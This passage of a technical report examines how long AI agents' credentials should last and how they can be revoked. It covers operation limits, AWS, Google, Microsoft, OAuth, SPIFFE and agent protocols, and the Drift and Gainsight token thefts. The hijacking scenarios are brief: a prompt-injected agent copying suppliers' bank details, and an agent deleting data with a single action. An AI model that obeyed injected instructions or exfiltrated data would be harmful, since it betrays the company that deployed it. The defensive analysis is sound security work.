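A lifetime of half a tick would also have allowed only 50 actions, with the same number of renewals as the operation limit. The advantage of an operation limit is that it still works when the agent's speed changes. An agent rarely has to renew when idle and has to renew more often when it speeds up. If a company instead sets a lifetime by assuming two actions a second, a thief with a thousand machines can take far more actions than the company planned for before the credential expires.

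### Where the operation limit did not come first

In the other two scenarios, a different method allowed fewer unauthorised actions than the operation limit. The first involves ten agents in a bank, some of which received their authority from other agents. Each agent has a 50% chance of acting in any tick, and the issuer revokes their access at tick 100. On average, immediate notification allowed 14.9 unauthorised actions, expiry 29.9, a 60-operation limit 32.3 and periodic checks 35.3.

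The agents in this scenario are slow, so they take a long time to use up 60 operations. The credentials last 120 ticks and had only 20 left when the revocation came, which favoured expiry. The operation limit also gave the least predictable total, with a standard deviation of 13.0 compared with about 3 for each of the other methods. The bound Parakhin proves was never broken, because it applies to each agent's credential separately and not to the group.

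In the last scenario, an agent jumps to 12 actions per tick and a monitoring system revokes its access automatically. Periodic checks every 10 ticks allowed 10.8 unauthorised actions on average, an operation limit of 100 allowed 16.0, immediate notification allowed 108, and expiry allowed about 2,951. The credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so none could expire before it ended. The 184-fold gap between expiry and the operation limit is therefore weak evidence about short lifetimes. A 60-tick lifetime would have allowed at most 720 actions at that speed, 45 times as many as the operation limit did.

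Parakhin accepts that no method is best everywhere and describes the operation limit as a reliable backstop. This is a reasonable reading of the results, because no credential exceeded its limit in any run, and the limit does not depend on guessing the agent's speed or how long a message takes to arrive.

### Harm before anyone notices

All these totals start at revocation. Misuse usually begins earlier, and the detection delay is the time from its start until someone or something notices it. Suppose a tick lasts one second and an outsider takes control of the database agent ten minutes before the issuer revokes its permission. At 100 actions a second, the agent carries out 60,000 harmful actions in those ten minutes. An operation limit of 50 doesn't prevent this, because the issuer has no reason yet to refuse a renewal.

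Adding the actions after revocation brings the total to 66,000 with expiry and 60,050 with the operation limit, so the 120-fold gap shrinks to 9%. For an agent that can still renew, faster detection would prevent far more harm than any of the four methods.

An operation limit is much more useful against a stolen copy. A thief who can neither renew the credential nor avoid the count gets at most n actions after the theft, whether or not anyone notices it. With the same numbers, that means 50 actions instead of up to 6,000.

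### Who keeps the count?

In Parakhin's simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining operations, which is enough because every simulated agent follows the rules. A real thief would copy the token without the counter, and an attacker who controls the agent's software could reset the counter. The count therefore has to be kept where the holder cannot change it.

The verifier is the obvious place to count uses. The accounting database could store a count for each token it receives, refuse the token once the count reaches n, and delete the record when the token expires. This takes more work than checking an expiry time, but the database still does not need to contact the issuer.

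A limit on the number of actions per token is harder to enforce when several services accept the same token. If the limit is 50 and ten services each keep their own count, a thief can use the token 50 times at each, or 500 times in total. Each service could be given an equal share of the limit, but an honest agent that needs only one service would run out after five actions. A central counter would solve this, but every service would have to contact it before every action. The services could check for revocation in the same message, so a revoked credential would stop working at the next action. The central counter would still limit a theft that nobody had noticed, but it would no longer be needed to make up for slow revocation.

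Operation limits therefore seem most practical for a token that only one service accepts, like the invoice agent's.

### Why keep an expiry time as well?

Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about ten actions a second should not hold time-limited credentials. But replacing expiry altogether would be a mistake, because a token with 50 unused operations and no expiry time would still work if someone found it in a log next year. South is more careful, objecting only to relying "solely" on expiry.

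With both a time limit and an operation limit, a stolen copy allows at most n or vT actions, whichever is smaller. Suppose the invoice agent's one-hour token also has a limit of 600 operations. At two actions a second, the agent would have to renew it every five minutes. A thief with a thousand machines could take 600 actions instead of 7.2 million, and none once the hour was up.

### The worst fifty actions

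Fifty actions can still do a great deal of harm, since the agent at PocketOS did its damage with one. A single query can copy one supplier's address or the whole supplier list, and either counts as one action under an operation limit. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging n actions and leaves this as an open problem.

If an attacker can take n actions before the credential expires, the worst-case harm is the total harm from the n most harmful actions that the credential permits. Suppose that deleting the ledger costs the company $1 million and that every other action costs it $1. An attacker with 6,000 actions can do $1,005,999 of damage, and one with 50 actions can do $1,000,049. Cutting the number of actions by a factor of 120 reduces the harm by 0.6%. If the credential did not permit deletion, the same cut would reduce the harm from $6,000 to $50.

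Lifetimes and operation limits work better when the credential's scope excludes the most harmful actions. The invoice agent needs to read thousands of records but has no reason to delete the ledger. Its token could permit 600 queries and no deletions, and the company could require a person to approve any deletion separately.

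## How do cloud, OAuth and SPIFFE credentials expire and renew?

The invoice agent's one-hour token is close to the default in systems companies use today. These systems differ more in what an agent must present to renew a credential and in what an operator can do before it expires.

### Temporary credentials on AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues temporary credentials through its Security Token Service (STS). A company first creates a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time, and lists who may use it. Suppose the accounting database runs on AWS, and the company creates a role that can read invoices and payments.

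To take on the role, the agent's software presents proof of an identity on that list. The proof can be another AWS credential or a signed token from an outside login system that the company has told AWS to trust. STS returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, which all expire together. The software signs each request with the secret key and attaches the session token. It never sends the secret key with the request, so a thief who intercepts one request cannot use it to make different ones. But a thief who copies all three values can sign requests as the agent does.

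AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives a default credential lifetime of one hour and a minimum of 15 minutes. A company can set each role's maximum anywhere from one to 12 hours. The 15-minute minimum rules out the lifetimes of under a minute needed against the fastest attacks.

AWS sets a shorter limit when an agent uses one role to take on another, which is called role chaining. Suppose the invoice agent uses its first role to take on a second one that can read the purchasing department's orders. The second credential lasts at most one hour, even if the company has set that role's maximum to 12 hours. The agent can still have access for longer than an hour, because it can keep requesting new credentials for the second role while its first credential is valid.

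AWS lists two other STS calls with much longer defaults, GetSessionToken and GetFederationToken. When an IAM user (an AWS identity that can have a long-term key) makes either call, the credentials last 12 hours by default and up to 36 hours. A developer who doesn't set a duration therefore gets a credential that lasts 12 times as long as a role's default, and the company still has to protect the long-term key.

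### Renewing and revoking on AWS

An agent cannot extend an STS credential, so it must get a new one. On AWS's own computing services, this happens automatically. For virtual machines, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. The maximum lifetime set on the role does not apply to these credentials, so lowering it to one hour does not shorten them.

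Elsewhere, the agent's software has to call STS again and present its original proof. A company can also let a role assume itself, so that the current credential is enough to get the next one. This is convenient for a long job, but someone who steals a copy of the credential may be able to renew it too.

An operator can end access early by rejecting every credential that STS issued for the role before a chosen time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, AWS adds a rule to the role that denies all actions to those credentials. If the operator does this at 9:20, the rule blocks the invoice agent's credential from 9:00. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds ahead, at roughly 9:20:30, to block credentials renewed while the rule is still spreading through its systems. A credential issued at 9:21 works normally.

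The rule works because AWS checks both the credential's expiry time and the role's current permissions when a request arrives. The operator does not need to know how many copies of the credential exist or who holds them, so the rule is effective against a stolen copy that the thief cannot renew.

The rule does much less against a hijacked agent, which can request a new credential at 9:21 like any other user of the role. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* therefore tells operators to change the permissions of the user or role as well. The rule also affects everyone who shares the role, so if the company runs twenty agents under one role, revoking access for one interrupts all twenty. Giving each agent a separate role lets operators revoke one agent's access without interrupting the others. The rule does not affect long-term keys, because requests signed with them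 carry no issue time to check.

### Google's and Microsoft's defaults

Google Cloud gives a program an identity called a service account. The agent's software authenticates as an identity allowed to act for that account and receives an access token. Google Cloud's *Method* page for generating these tokens lists one hour as both the default and the normal maximum lifetime. A company can raise the maximum to 12 hours for particular service accounts, but only through an organisation-wide policy. On AWS, the equivalent limit is a setting on each role.

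Google does not renew short-lived service account tokens automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts*. The agent's software has to request each new one, and Google can refuse if the agent has lost its right to act for the service account. To end access before a token expires, an operator can disable the service account or remove its permissions.

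Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, gives a typical access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, with an average of 75. According to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*, customers can choose a lifetime between 10 minutes and one day, except for managed identities, which Microsoft creates and manages for programs running on its cloud. The operator of an AI agent with a managed identity therefore cannot shorten the lifetime of the agent's tokens.

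### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Microsoft also issues some tokens that last 24 to 28 hours and considers them as safe as the shorter-lived ones. It pairs them with continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which the issuer notifies verifiers of changes that should end access. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates CAE's public preview to October 2020 and its general availability to January 2022.

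Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes what happens when an administrator revokes a user's access:

1. A program that supports CAE gets a long-lived access token from Entra ID and starts using it.
2. The administrator revokes the user's access, and Entra ID sends notice of this to the service the program is using.
3. The program presents its token again. The token has not expired, but the service finds the notice and rejects it.
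4. The service's reply tells the program to stop using its stored token and go back to Entra ID.
5. Entra ID checks the user's status again and asks the user to log in before it issues another token.

The program must be able to handle the reply in step 4, because older software treats any unexpired token as valid and would keep presenting it. Entra ID therefore issues the longer tokens only when both the program and the service support CAE. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

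Microsoft adopted this approach after trying shorter lifetimes, which it calls a "blunt object". It found that they made its products less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. This is useful evidence from a very large issuer, but Microsoft gives no figures, and the products were mainly ones that people use directly, such as Outlook. The annoyance doesn't apply to AI agents, although a failed renewal can still interrupt their work. Shorter lifetimes can also limit damage without eliminating the risk, for example by halving the time a thief has to use a stolen credential.

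CAE protects best when an event, such as someone disabling the account, triggers it. If a thief copies a 28-hour token and nobody notices, nobody disables the account, the service receives no notice, and the thief can use the token for up to 28 hours. That is about 22 times the 75-minute average for a normal token. A policy that accepts requests only from the company's own network addresses can remove much of this risk, because the service can reject requests from elsewhere. Without such a policy, Microsoft's claim that the longer tokens don't affect security seems too strong for undetected thefts.

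CAE also covers fewer of an AI agent's actions than of an employee's. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, a program acting under its own identity gets this protection only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data such as Microsoft 365 email and files. Three events can trigger CAE: an operator disables the program's identity, an operator deletes it, or Microsoft's monitoring rates it as high risk. CAE does not support managed identities.

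Microsoft tells its client software to renew a 24-hour token after 12 hours, which leaves another 12 hours to retry if the first attempt fails.

### Why OAuth uses two tokens

Google's and Microsoft's access tokens follow the OAuth family of standards, which also lets an agent act for a particular person. Suppose a finance manager lets the invoice agent read the manager's work email, because some suppliers send invoices there. The manager logs in with the issuer and approves the request, so the agent never receives the manager's password. The issuer then gives the agent's software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token and usually a refresh token.

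The agent's software can exchange the refresh token for a new access token, so the manager doesn't have to be present to approve the agent again every hour. The issuer can refuse the exchange if the manager has withdrawn approval or left the company.

A short-lived access token is useful even with a long-lived refresh token, because the access token has more chances to leak. The agent sends the access token to the email service with every request, perhaps thousands of times a day, and any log or intermediate server along the way might record it. The agent sends the refresh token only to the issuer, about 29 times a day if it renews every 50 minutes.

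Microsoft's refresh tokens remain valid until someone revokes them, as long as the program uses them at least once every 90 days. Customers have been unable to set a shorter limit since January 2021. An agent that works every day could keep renewing its access for years from a single approval, and anyone who obtained its refresh token might be able to do the same.

An agent that acts for the company rather than for a particular user normally gets no refresh token, so it authenticates to the issuer again each time it needs a new access token. If it authenticates with a static secret, the short-lived token depends on a long-lived secret, which deserves most of the protection. If the agent's platform can prove its identity instead, the company can avoid having a static secret.

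OAuth sets no maximum lifetime for either token. Each issuer chooses its own, so the figures for Google and Microsoft differ even though both use the same standards.

### Catching a stolen refresh token

An issuer can make refresh tokens safer through refresh-token rotation, which means replacing the token each time the agent uses it. The issuer cancels the old token but keeps a record that it belonged to the same approval as the new one, so it can recognise the old token if someone tries to use it again.

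Suppose the agent gets its first refresh token at 9:00 and a thief copies it at 9:10. At 9:50, the agent exchanges it for a new access token and a second refresh token. If the thief tries the first refresh token at 10:05, the issuer treats the reuse as a sign that two parties have a copy. It cannot determine which one is the thief, so it cancels the second refresh token too. The thief gets no new tokens, and the finance manager has to approve the agent again.

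If the thief uses the refresh token first, at 9:30, the issuer detects the reuse when the agent tries to renew at 9:50. The issuer then cancels the thief's refresh token, but the thief still has the access token issued at 9:30. Its short lifetime limits the damage by ending the thief's access at 10:30, or sooner if the email service can detect the revocation.

Refresh token rotation detects theft only if both the agent and the thief try to renew. If the agent finishes its job before it next needs to renew, it never presents the old token, and the thief can continue without raising an alarm. Rotation can also raise a false alarm when the issuer's reply is lost on the network and the agent retries with a refresh token it has already used, which looks just like theft.

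*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2025 as RFC 9700, requires issuers to either rotate refresh tokens for "public clients" or bind those tokens to a key. Public clients are programs that cannot securely store a secret of their own, such as an agent installed on an employee's laptop. RFC 9700 also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, which would eventually end access for an agent that has stopped working.

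### Binding a token to a key

Key binding stops a stolen token from working unless the thief can also use the matching private key. One method is *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (DPoP, RFC 9449, 2023). The agent's software creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign a short proof when it requests a token. The issuer then puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token.

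The software must then sign a new proof for every request. The proof contains the request type, the destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the access token. The email service checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the one in the token and rejects proofs that are too old. An intruder who finds the token in a log cannot produce a valid proof, even if the token has 55 minutes left.

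For this kind of leak, key binding protects better than any practical lifetime, because the thief can't use the stolen credential at all. DPoP also improves on AWS's signed requests in one respect, because the private key can stay in secure hardware that signs proofs but never releases the key. AWS STS creates the secret key and sends it with the rest of the credential, so a program that saves the credential to a file may leak everything a thief needs.

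Key binding does not stop a hijacked agent from making harmful requests, because the agent's software signs proofs for those too. An attacker who can run code inside that software could also have it sign proofs with future timestamps, then use them later from another machine. RFC 9449 lets a service prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh value from the service.

### Who can revoke an OAuth token?

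RFC 7009, the token revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, is designed to let the program that holds a token, here the agent's software, ask the issuer to cancel it. Issuers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens and should be able to cancel access tokens. When an issuer cancels a refresh token at the software's request, it should, if it can, also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval.

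Revocation requested by the client suits an honest agent that has finished its work. The invoice agent could cancel its tokens at 13:50 instead of leaving one valid until 14:10. A hijacked agent has no reason to make that request, so the operator has to revoke the tokens through the issuer's administrative tools. The issuer then still has to notify the verifiers. Insinuator contrasts RFC 7009, in which the client notifies the issuer of a revocation, with CAE, in which the issuer and the verifiers notify each other directly.

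Without a channel like CAE, the operator's most reliable option is often to revoke the refresh token and wait for the access token to expire.

### SPIFFE checks the machine and then the program

In all these systems, an agent must prove its identity before it can get a short-lived credential. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying software, aims to remove the need to give each program a secret for this purpose. SPIRE, a widely used issuer, implements those standards. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, justifies SPIRE's short credential lifetimes as protection against stolen keys. Replacing keys by hand every hour would be impractical, so SPIRE does it automatically.

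An operator first registers the program, which SPIFFE calls a workload, and lists the conditions it must meet. In Vega's example, a payments service must run in a certain security group on Amazon's cloud, in a certain part of the company's cluster, under a certain account and from a certain software image. The software that runs an AI agent could have a similar list.

SPIRE then checks the machine and the program separately. A small SPIRE program runs on each machine and deals with a central SPIRE server. SPIRE calls this small program an agent, although it has nothing to do with AI, so "local helper" is a clearer name for it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the checks, which go as follows on an Amazon virtual machine:

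1. The local helper gets a document from AWS that identifies the machine and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server asks AWS whether the document is genuine. If it is, the server gives the local helper its own credential and a list of the programs that may run on that machine.
3. The local helper gets credentials for those programs from the server and stores them.
4. The AI agent's software asks the local helper for a credential. It does not present a password, a key or even its own name.
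5. The local helper asks the operating system which process made the request and looks up details such as its user account and location on disk.
6. If the details match the conditions the operator registered, the local helper hands over the credential.

This process, called attestation, makes it harder for an intruder on another machine to renew a stolen credential, because there is no renewal secret to steal with it. The intruder would have to run a program that passes the checks on an approved machine.

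Attestation does not detect prompt injection, and it cannot distinguish between agents in the same process. If a company runs twenty AI agents inside one process, SPIRE gives that process one identity and cannot withdraw it from just one agent. Running the agents as separate processes with separate registrations lets the company cut them off individually.

### SPIRE's one-hour and five-minute defaults

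SPIRE issues two main kinds of identity document, which SPIFFE calls SVIDs. One is an X.509 certificate, the format websites use to prove their identity. It comes with a private key that the program uses to prove the certificate belongs to it. The other is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed bearer token.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for certificates and five minutes for JWTs. The shorter JWT lifetime makes sense because anyone who copies a JWT can use it until it expires, while a copied certificate is of little use without the private key, which the program keeps. For this reason, Vega advises using certificates whenever possible and keeping JWTs for cases where an intermediate server prevents a direct secure connection between two programs.

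An operator can change both defaults, either for the whole system or for one program. The sample configuration in SPIRE's documentation sets certificate lifetimes to six hours, so a company that copies it would get six times the default.

The local helper renews a certificate halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. A one-hour certificate issued at 9:00 gets a replacement at about 9:30, which leaves half an hour to fix any problem with the server. A company that uses much longer certificates can instead choose how much time should remain at renewal. If it chooses 60 hours for a 72-hour certificate, for example, the local helper renews after 12 hours. The remaining time must be at least 24 hours, and the certificate must be at least 12 hours old at renewal, so this option does not apply to short-lived certificates. It does not apply to JWTs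 either.

Renewing early has a cost for damage limitation. If an agent renews after a fraction f of its credential's lifetime T, then at any moment during normal operation

time left on the current credential = between (1 − f)T and T

If a client renews a credential of lifetime T after a fraction f of that lifetime, the credential has (1 − f/2)T left on average. The time left is how long an agent can continue after the issuer decides to refuse its next renewal, if the operator takes no other step. With SPIRE's one-hour certificate and f = 1/2, a program always has at least 30 minutes left, and 45 on average. For the invoice agent's token, f is 5/6 and the average is 35 minutes. For Microsoft's 24-hour token, which the client renews after 12 hours, the average is 18 hours. Two systems with the same credential lifetime can therefore limit harm to different extents if they renew at different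 points.

### What can a SPIRE operator do before expiry?

A SPIRE operator can stop a program's next renewal by deleting its registration. The local helper contacts the server about every five seconds by default, so the change should reach it quickly. The operator can also remove a machine's approval or ban it from getting approval again. None of these steps changes a certificate the program already has, and SPIFFE lists no command for revoking a single SVID.

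The server does have a command for revoking one of its signing keys. The operator prepares and activates a new key, then revokes the old one, and SPIRE signals the other programs to stop trusting the old key. Every credential signed with that key then fails, including those of programs that are working properly. This is reasonable if someone steals the signing key, but drastic if the operator only needs to stop one invoice agent.

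A more precise option is to change the rules at the verifier. SPIFFE establishes who a program is and leaves its permissions to other systems. If the accounting database keeps its own list of accepted identities, the operator can remove the agent from it. The database will then refuse new requests under that identity, whether they come from the agent or from a thief with its certificate and key. If ten services accept the identity, the operator has to update all ten. Any service the operator forgets will accept a stolen certificate only until its short lifetime ends.

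### What agent protocols require

AI agents increasingly reach tools through protocols designed for agents. The most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories.

MCP builds on OAuth for connections over the web. The November 2025 version of its authorisation specification says issuers should use short-lived access tokens and must rotate refresh tokens for public clients. It doesn't specify how long "short-lived" is, and "should" in such documents means an issuer may depart from the advice for a good reason. A service must also check that an access token was meant for it.

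Authorisation is optional in MCP. Under the specification, a tool that runs on the same machine as the AI application and communicates with it directly should take credentials from the local environment instead of following the OAuth process. Those credentials could be a static API key in a settings file, so a company could follow the specification and still give its agent a key that never expires.

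An MCP server, the program that offers a tool to the agent, often has to use another service. The MCP specification forbids the server to pass on the agent's token, so it needs a separate credential. This rule stops the agent's token from working with services it was not meant for, but the two credentials can have very different lifetimes. An agent might connect to an MCP server with a 15-minute token while the server connects to an accounting database with a year-old key. When the token expires, the agent loses access through that server, but anyone who has taken the server's key can still reach the database.

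Lifetime rules are similarly loose in three other protocols. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and CORAL, a framework that also lets agents pay each other through a blockchain. They found that A2A does not enforce expiry, so some tokens last for hours. ACP recommends short-lived tokens but leaves enforcement optional. CORAL's tokens last 24 hours by default, and some of its session identifiers may remain usable after that unless somebody revokes them.

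The evidence is stronger for CORAL and ACP than for A2A, because Louck and colleagues tested CORAL and an implementation of ACP themselves but relied on earlier literature for A2A. Their description of A2A also mentions "short-lived" tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that nothing limits their lifetime. The most likely explanation is that A2A is meant to use short-lived tokens but leaves the actual limit to whichever issuer a company uses. In that case, an A2A agent's token would last 60 to 90 minutes if it came from Microsoft, but might last days if it came from a badly configured issuer.

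Louck and colleagues also looked at what happens when someone withdraws an agent's permission. In A2A, other agents may continue to accept a stored token because there is no central signal to stop. ACP refreshes permissions at intervals, but delays in updating its registry can leave a withdrawn permission active for a while. CORAL records payment permissions on a blockchain, where every participant can check their current state. Louck and colleagues consider this the best protection of the three. A firm expiry time is most useful when a withdrawal may be missed or delayed, but none of the three protocols guarantees a short one.

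To find out how long an agent's credentials last, a company has to check the issuer's settings and any keys that the agent's tools use to reach other services, because using a modern protocol does not guarantee short lifetimes.

### The systems compared

The table leaves out MCP, A2A and ACP because they take their lifetimes from the issuer.

| System | What the agent presents | What it receives | Lifetime | Renewal | Options before expiry |
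|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role | An AWS credential or a trusted login token | Key ID, secret key and session token | 1 hour by default; 15 minutes to 12 hours; at most 1 hour when chaining roles | New request, or automatic on AWS's computing services | Deny all credentials issued before a set time; change the role's permissions |
| Google service account | Proof that it may act for the account | Access token | 1 hour by default; up to 12 hours if the organisation allows it | New request | Disable the account or remove its permissions |
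| Microsoft Entra ID | A refresh token or the program's own credential | Access token | 60–90 minutes by default; 24–28 hours with CAE | New request, usually halfway through the lifetime | With CAE, notify the service to reject the token |
| OAuth in general | A user's approval, then a refresh token | Access token and often a new refresh token | Set by the issuer | Exchange the refresh token | Cancel the refresh token; cancel the access token if verifiers can find out |
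| SPIRE certificate | Nothing; SPIRE checks the machine and program | X.509 certificate and private key | 1 hour by default | Automatic, halfway through the lifetime | Stop renewal; remove the identity at each verifier; revoke the signing key |
| SPIRE token | Nothing; SPIRE checks the machine and program | JWT | 5 minutes by default | The program requests another | Same as for the certificate |

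## When does access or harm continue after a credential expires?

Expiry ends access only if the holder cannot get another credential. A hijacked agent usually can, because it still passes the issuer's identity check. How long the misuse lasts depends mainly on how quickly it is detected.

### How long can a hijacked agent keep renewing?

Suppose an agent renews its credential at the moment of expiry, and each renewal check has a probability q of catching misuse. If the hijacking starts at a random point in a credential's lifetime, the first check comes after T/2 on average. It takes 1/q checks on average to catch the agent, so after the first check there are on average 1/q − 1 more waits of length T. The total is

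expected exposure = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

With a 15-minute lifetime and an illustrative 0.1 probability (q) that each renewal check catches the compromise, the expected exposure is 142.5 minutes, or nine and a half lifetimes. A perfect check would reduce it to 7.5 minutes. A check that verifies only identity has a q of 0 against a hijacked agent, so the agent can keep renewing, with no limit on exposure, until somebody stops it by other means.

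Some hijackings last much longer than average. With a q of 0.1, about one in ten gets past 22 checks in a row, which takes more than five hours.

Cutting the lifetime to five minutes reduces the expected exposure to 47.5 minutes if q stays at 0.1. But q may fall, because the issuer has only a third as much new behaviour to examine at each check. If q falls to a third of its earlier value, the expected exposure is 147.5 minutes, slightly longer than with the 15-minute lifetime, despite three times as many renewals.

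The issuer could avoid this by looking further back, for example examining the last 15 minutes of activity every five minutes. But the formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the agent, and these checks would overlap. Most of the activity examined at 9:15 would already have been examined at 9:10, and a check that missed the misuse the first time would probably miss it again.

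The expected exposure depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose half of all hijackings have a 0.2 probability of being caught at each check, and the check can never detect the other half. The average q is still 0.1, but the expected exposure has no bound because half of the hijacked agents can renew forever. A company can guard against this by limiting how long an agent may keep renewing. The invoice agent's job should take about five hours, so the issuer could refuse all renewals after six hours unless a person extends the job.

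### What would a renewal check have to examine?

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, warns that a token may stay valid long after the conditions that justified it have changed. A renewal that only repeats the identity check has the same weakness. To catch such changes, the issuer would have to check the state of the task, the owner's approval and the agent's behaviour.

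The state of the task is the easiest to check. The issuer can look up whether the invoice job is still open in the company's scheduling system, and refuse to renew the credential once the job has finished. It shouldn't ask the agent, since a hijacked agent could say it needs more time. Other agents' actions also matter. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that are each allowed to buy one item. Each can stay within its own limit while together they exceed the limit for the whole task, so the system needs a shared record of what they have bought.

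*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the owner approve a standing permission, from which the system derives a short-lived credential for each task. The system first fetches the owner's current rules, so if the finance manager tightens a rule at 11:00, the next task's credential reflects the change without anyone reauthorising the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) ties the credential more closely to a person. The service checks the person's signed mandate before it issues a token, and for certain actions the person must approve that exact action on their own device.

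Asking the owner to approve every renewal would not work well. With a five-minute lifetime, the finance manager would get about 60 requests during the invoice job, and South warns that people who face thousands of authorisation requests will start approving them by reflex. The issuer could more realistically check that the owner has not withdrawn approval, but an owner who has noticed nothing wrong will not have withdrawn it.

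Checks on the task and on approval would therefore miss a prompt injection at 9:40, because the job would still be open and the manager would still want it done. Only a check on the agent's behaviour could catch it. Surapani and colleagues list several signs that should lead a company to revoke an agent's access, including a changed prompt or model, tampering with its stored memory and an abnormal pattern of tool calls.

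The issuer normally sees none of this, because the agent sends its queries directly to the database. The issuer would need the database's logs before each renewal, and even those might not be enough, since the invoice agent reads supplier records all day as part of its job. If an injected instruction made the agent copy suppliers' bank details, the only sign might be where the agent sent them, which would appear in the email service's logs.

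### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. Many companies using Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and some had connected it to their email. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025).

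Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, between March and June 2025 the attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. They then got into Drift's systems on AWS and took the OAuth tokens that Drift used to reach its customers' data. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either system.

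*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the theft itself. The attackers stole data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to the paper. On 9 August, they also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The Hacker News reports that the attackers stole refresh tokens too, while Larsen and colleagues mention only the theft of "OAuth tokens". The timing is consistent with stolen refresh tokens. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found that the attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and could still log in on 17 August. Either they could renew their access, or the access tokens lasted far longer than the usual hour.

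On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), this cut the attackers off from the Salesforce accounts they had reached through Drift. The revocation came 12 days after the first known theft. The attackers may already have had what they wanted by then, since Cloudflare saw no activity from them after 17 August.

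Some of the stolen access had to be revoked separately. Google announced on 28 August that it had revoked the tokens for Drift's email connection. Salesloft replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. But Salesloft could not cancel the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so those customers had to revoke them with each service.

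The victims also learned of the theft late. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, notes that in its 20 August notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected, six days after the attackers had exported its data.

If the attackers had held one-hour access tokens and no refresh tokens, the token they first used at Cloudflare would have expired before midnight on 12 August. They spent the next few days exploring the account before the bulk export on 17 August, which would have failed with an expired token. However, the export took only three minutes and 22 seconds, so attackers who knew they had an hour might have explored less and exported the data at once. If they did hold refresh tokens, a shorter access token lifetime would only have made them renew more often.

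### Tokens that still worked after years

A second theft from Salesforce customers three months later is better evidence for expiry. It involved Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, reports that attackers tested about 250 of its OAuth tokens on 22 October 2025 to see which still worked. Between 16 and 19 November, they used the working ones to access customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce noticed on 19 November and revoked every active token for the connection.

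The next day, Mandiant received a file of 285 tokens from people who said they were the attackers. The tokens dated from October 2017 to August 2023. The investigators never found out where the tokens had leaked from, because Gainsight's logs went back only one year.

Parameswaran blames the tokens' long lives, since they stayed valid until somebody revoked or replaced them. Gainsight's tokens now refresh every few hours, and each refresh token works only once. If those rules had applied from the start, tokens copied in 2023 would almost certainly have been useless by 2025, even though nobody had noticed the leak. Expiry works best against old copies like these. The attackers at Drift used the tokens while the connection was active and might have been able to renew them.

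### Open connections and delegated credentials

A verifier enforces expiry only when it checks the credential. Some services check a token only when a program connects and then leave the connection open. If the accounting database works this way, the invoice agent could connect at 9:58 and still be sending queries at noon, even though its token expired at 10:00. The limit of vT actions per credential would no longer hold.

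Larsen and colleagues therefore advise Salesforce customers to set a time limit on sessions. Cloudflare removed all of Salesloft's software from its systems partly to stop the attackers from returning through "stale sessions". A service can also close each connection when its token expires, or check the expiry time on every request.

Access can also continue through other agents, and each handover can add almost a full credential lifetime. Suppose the invoice agent passes some work to a helper at 9:55 and obtains a one-hour credential for the helper, which can then work until 10:55. If the helper brings in a second helper in the same way at 10:50, access continues until 11:50, although the original token expired at 10:00 and nobody renewed any credential.

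An issuer can prevent access from continuing through a delegated credential by never letting that credential outlast the one it came from. It can also restrict who may delegate. *Agent Authenticator* would let an agent pass on only a narrower task, and only if the person's signed mandate allows it. South treats long chains of agents as an unsolved problem, because there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step.

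### Jobs that a service has already accepted

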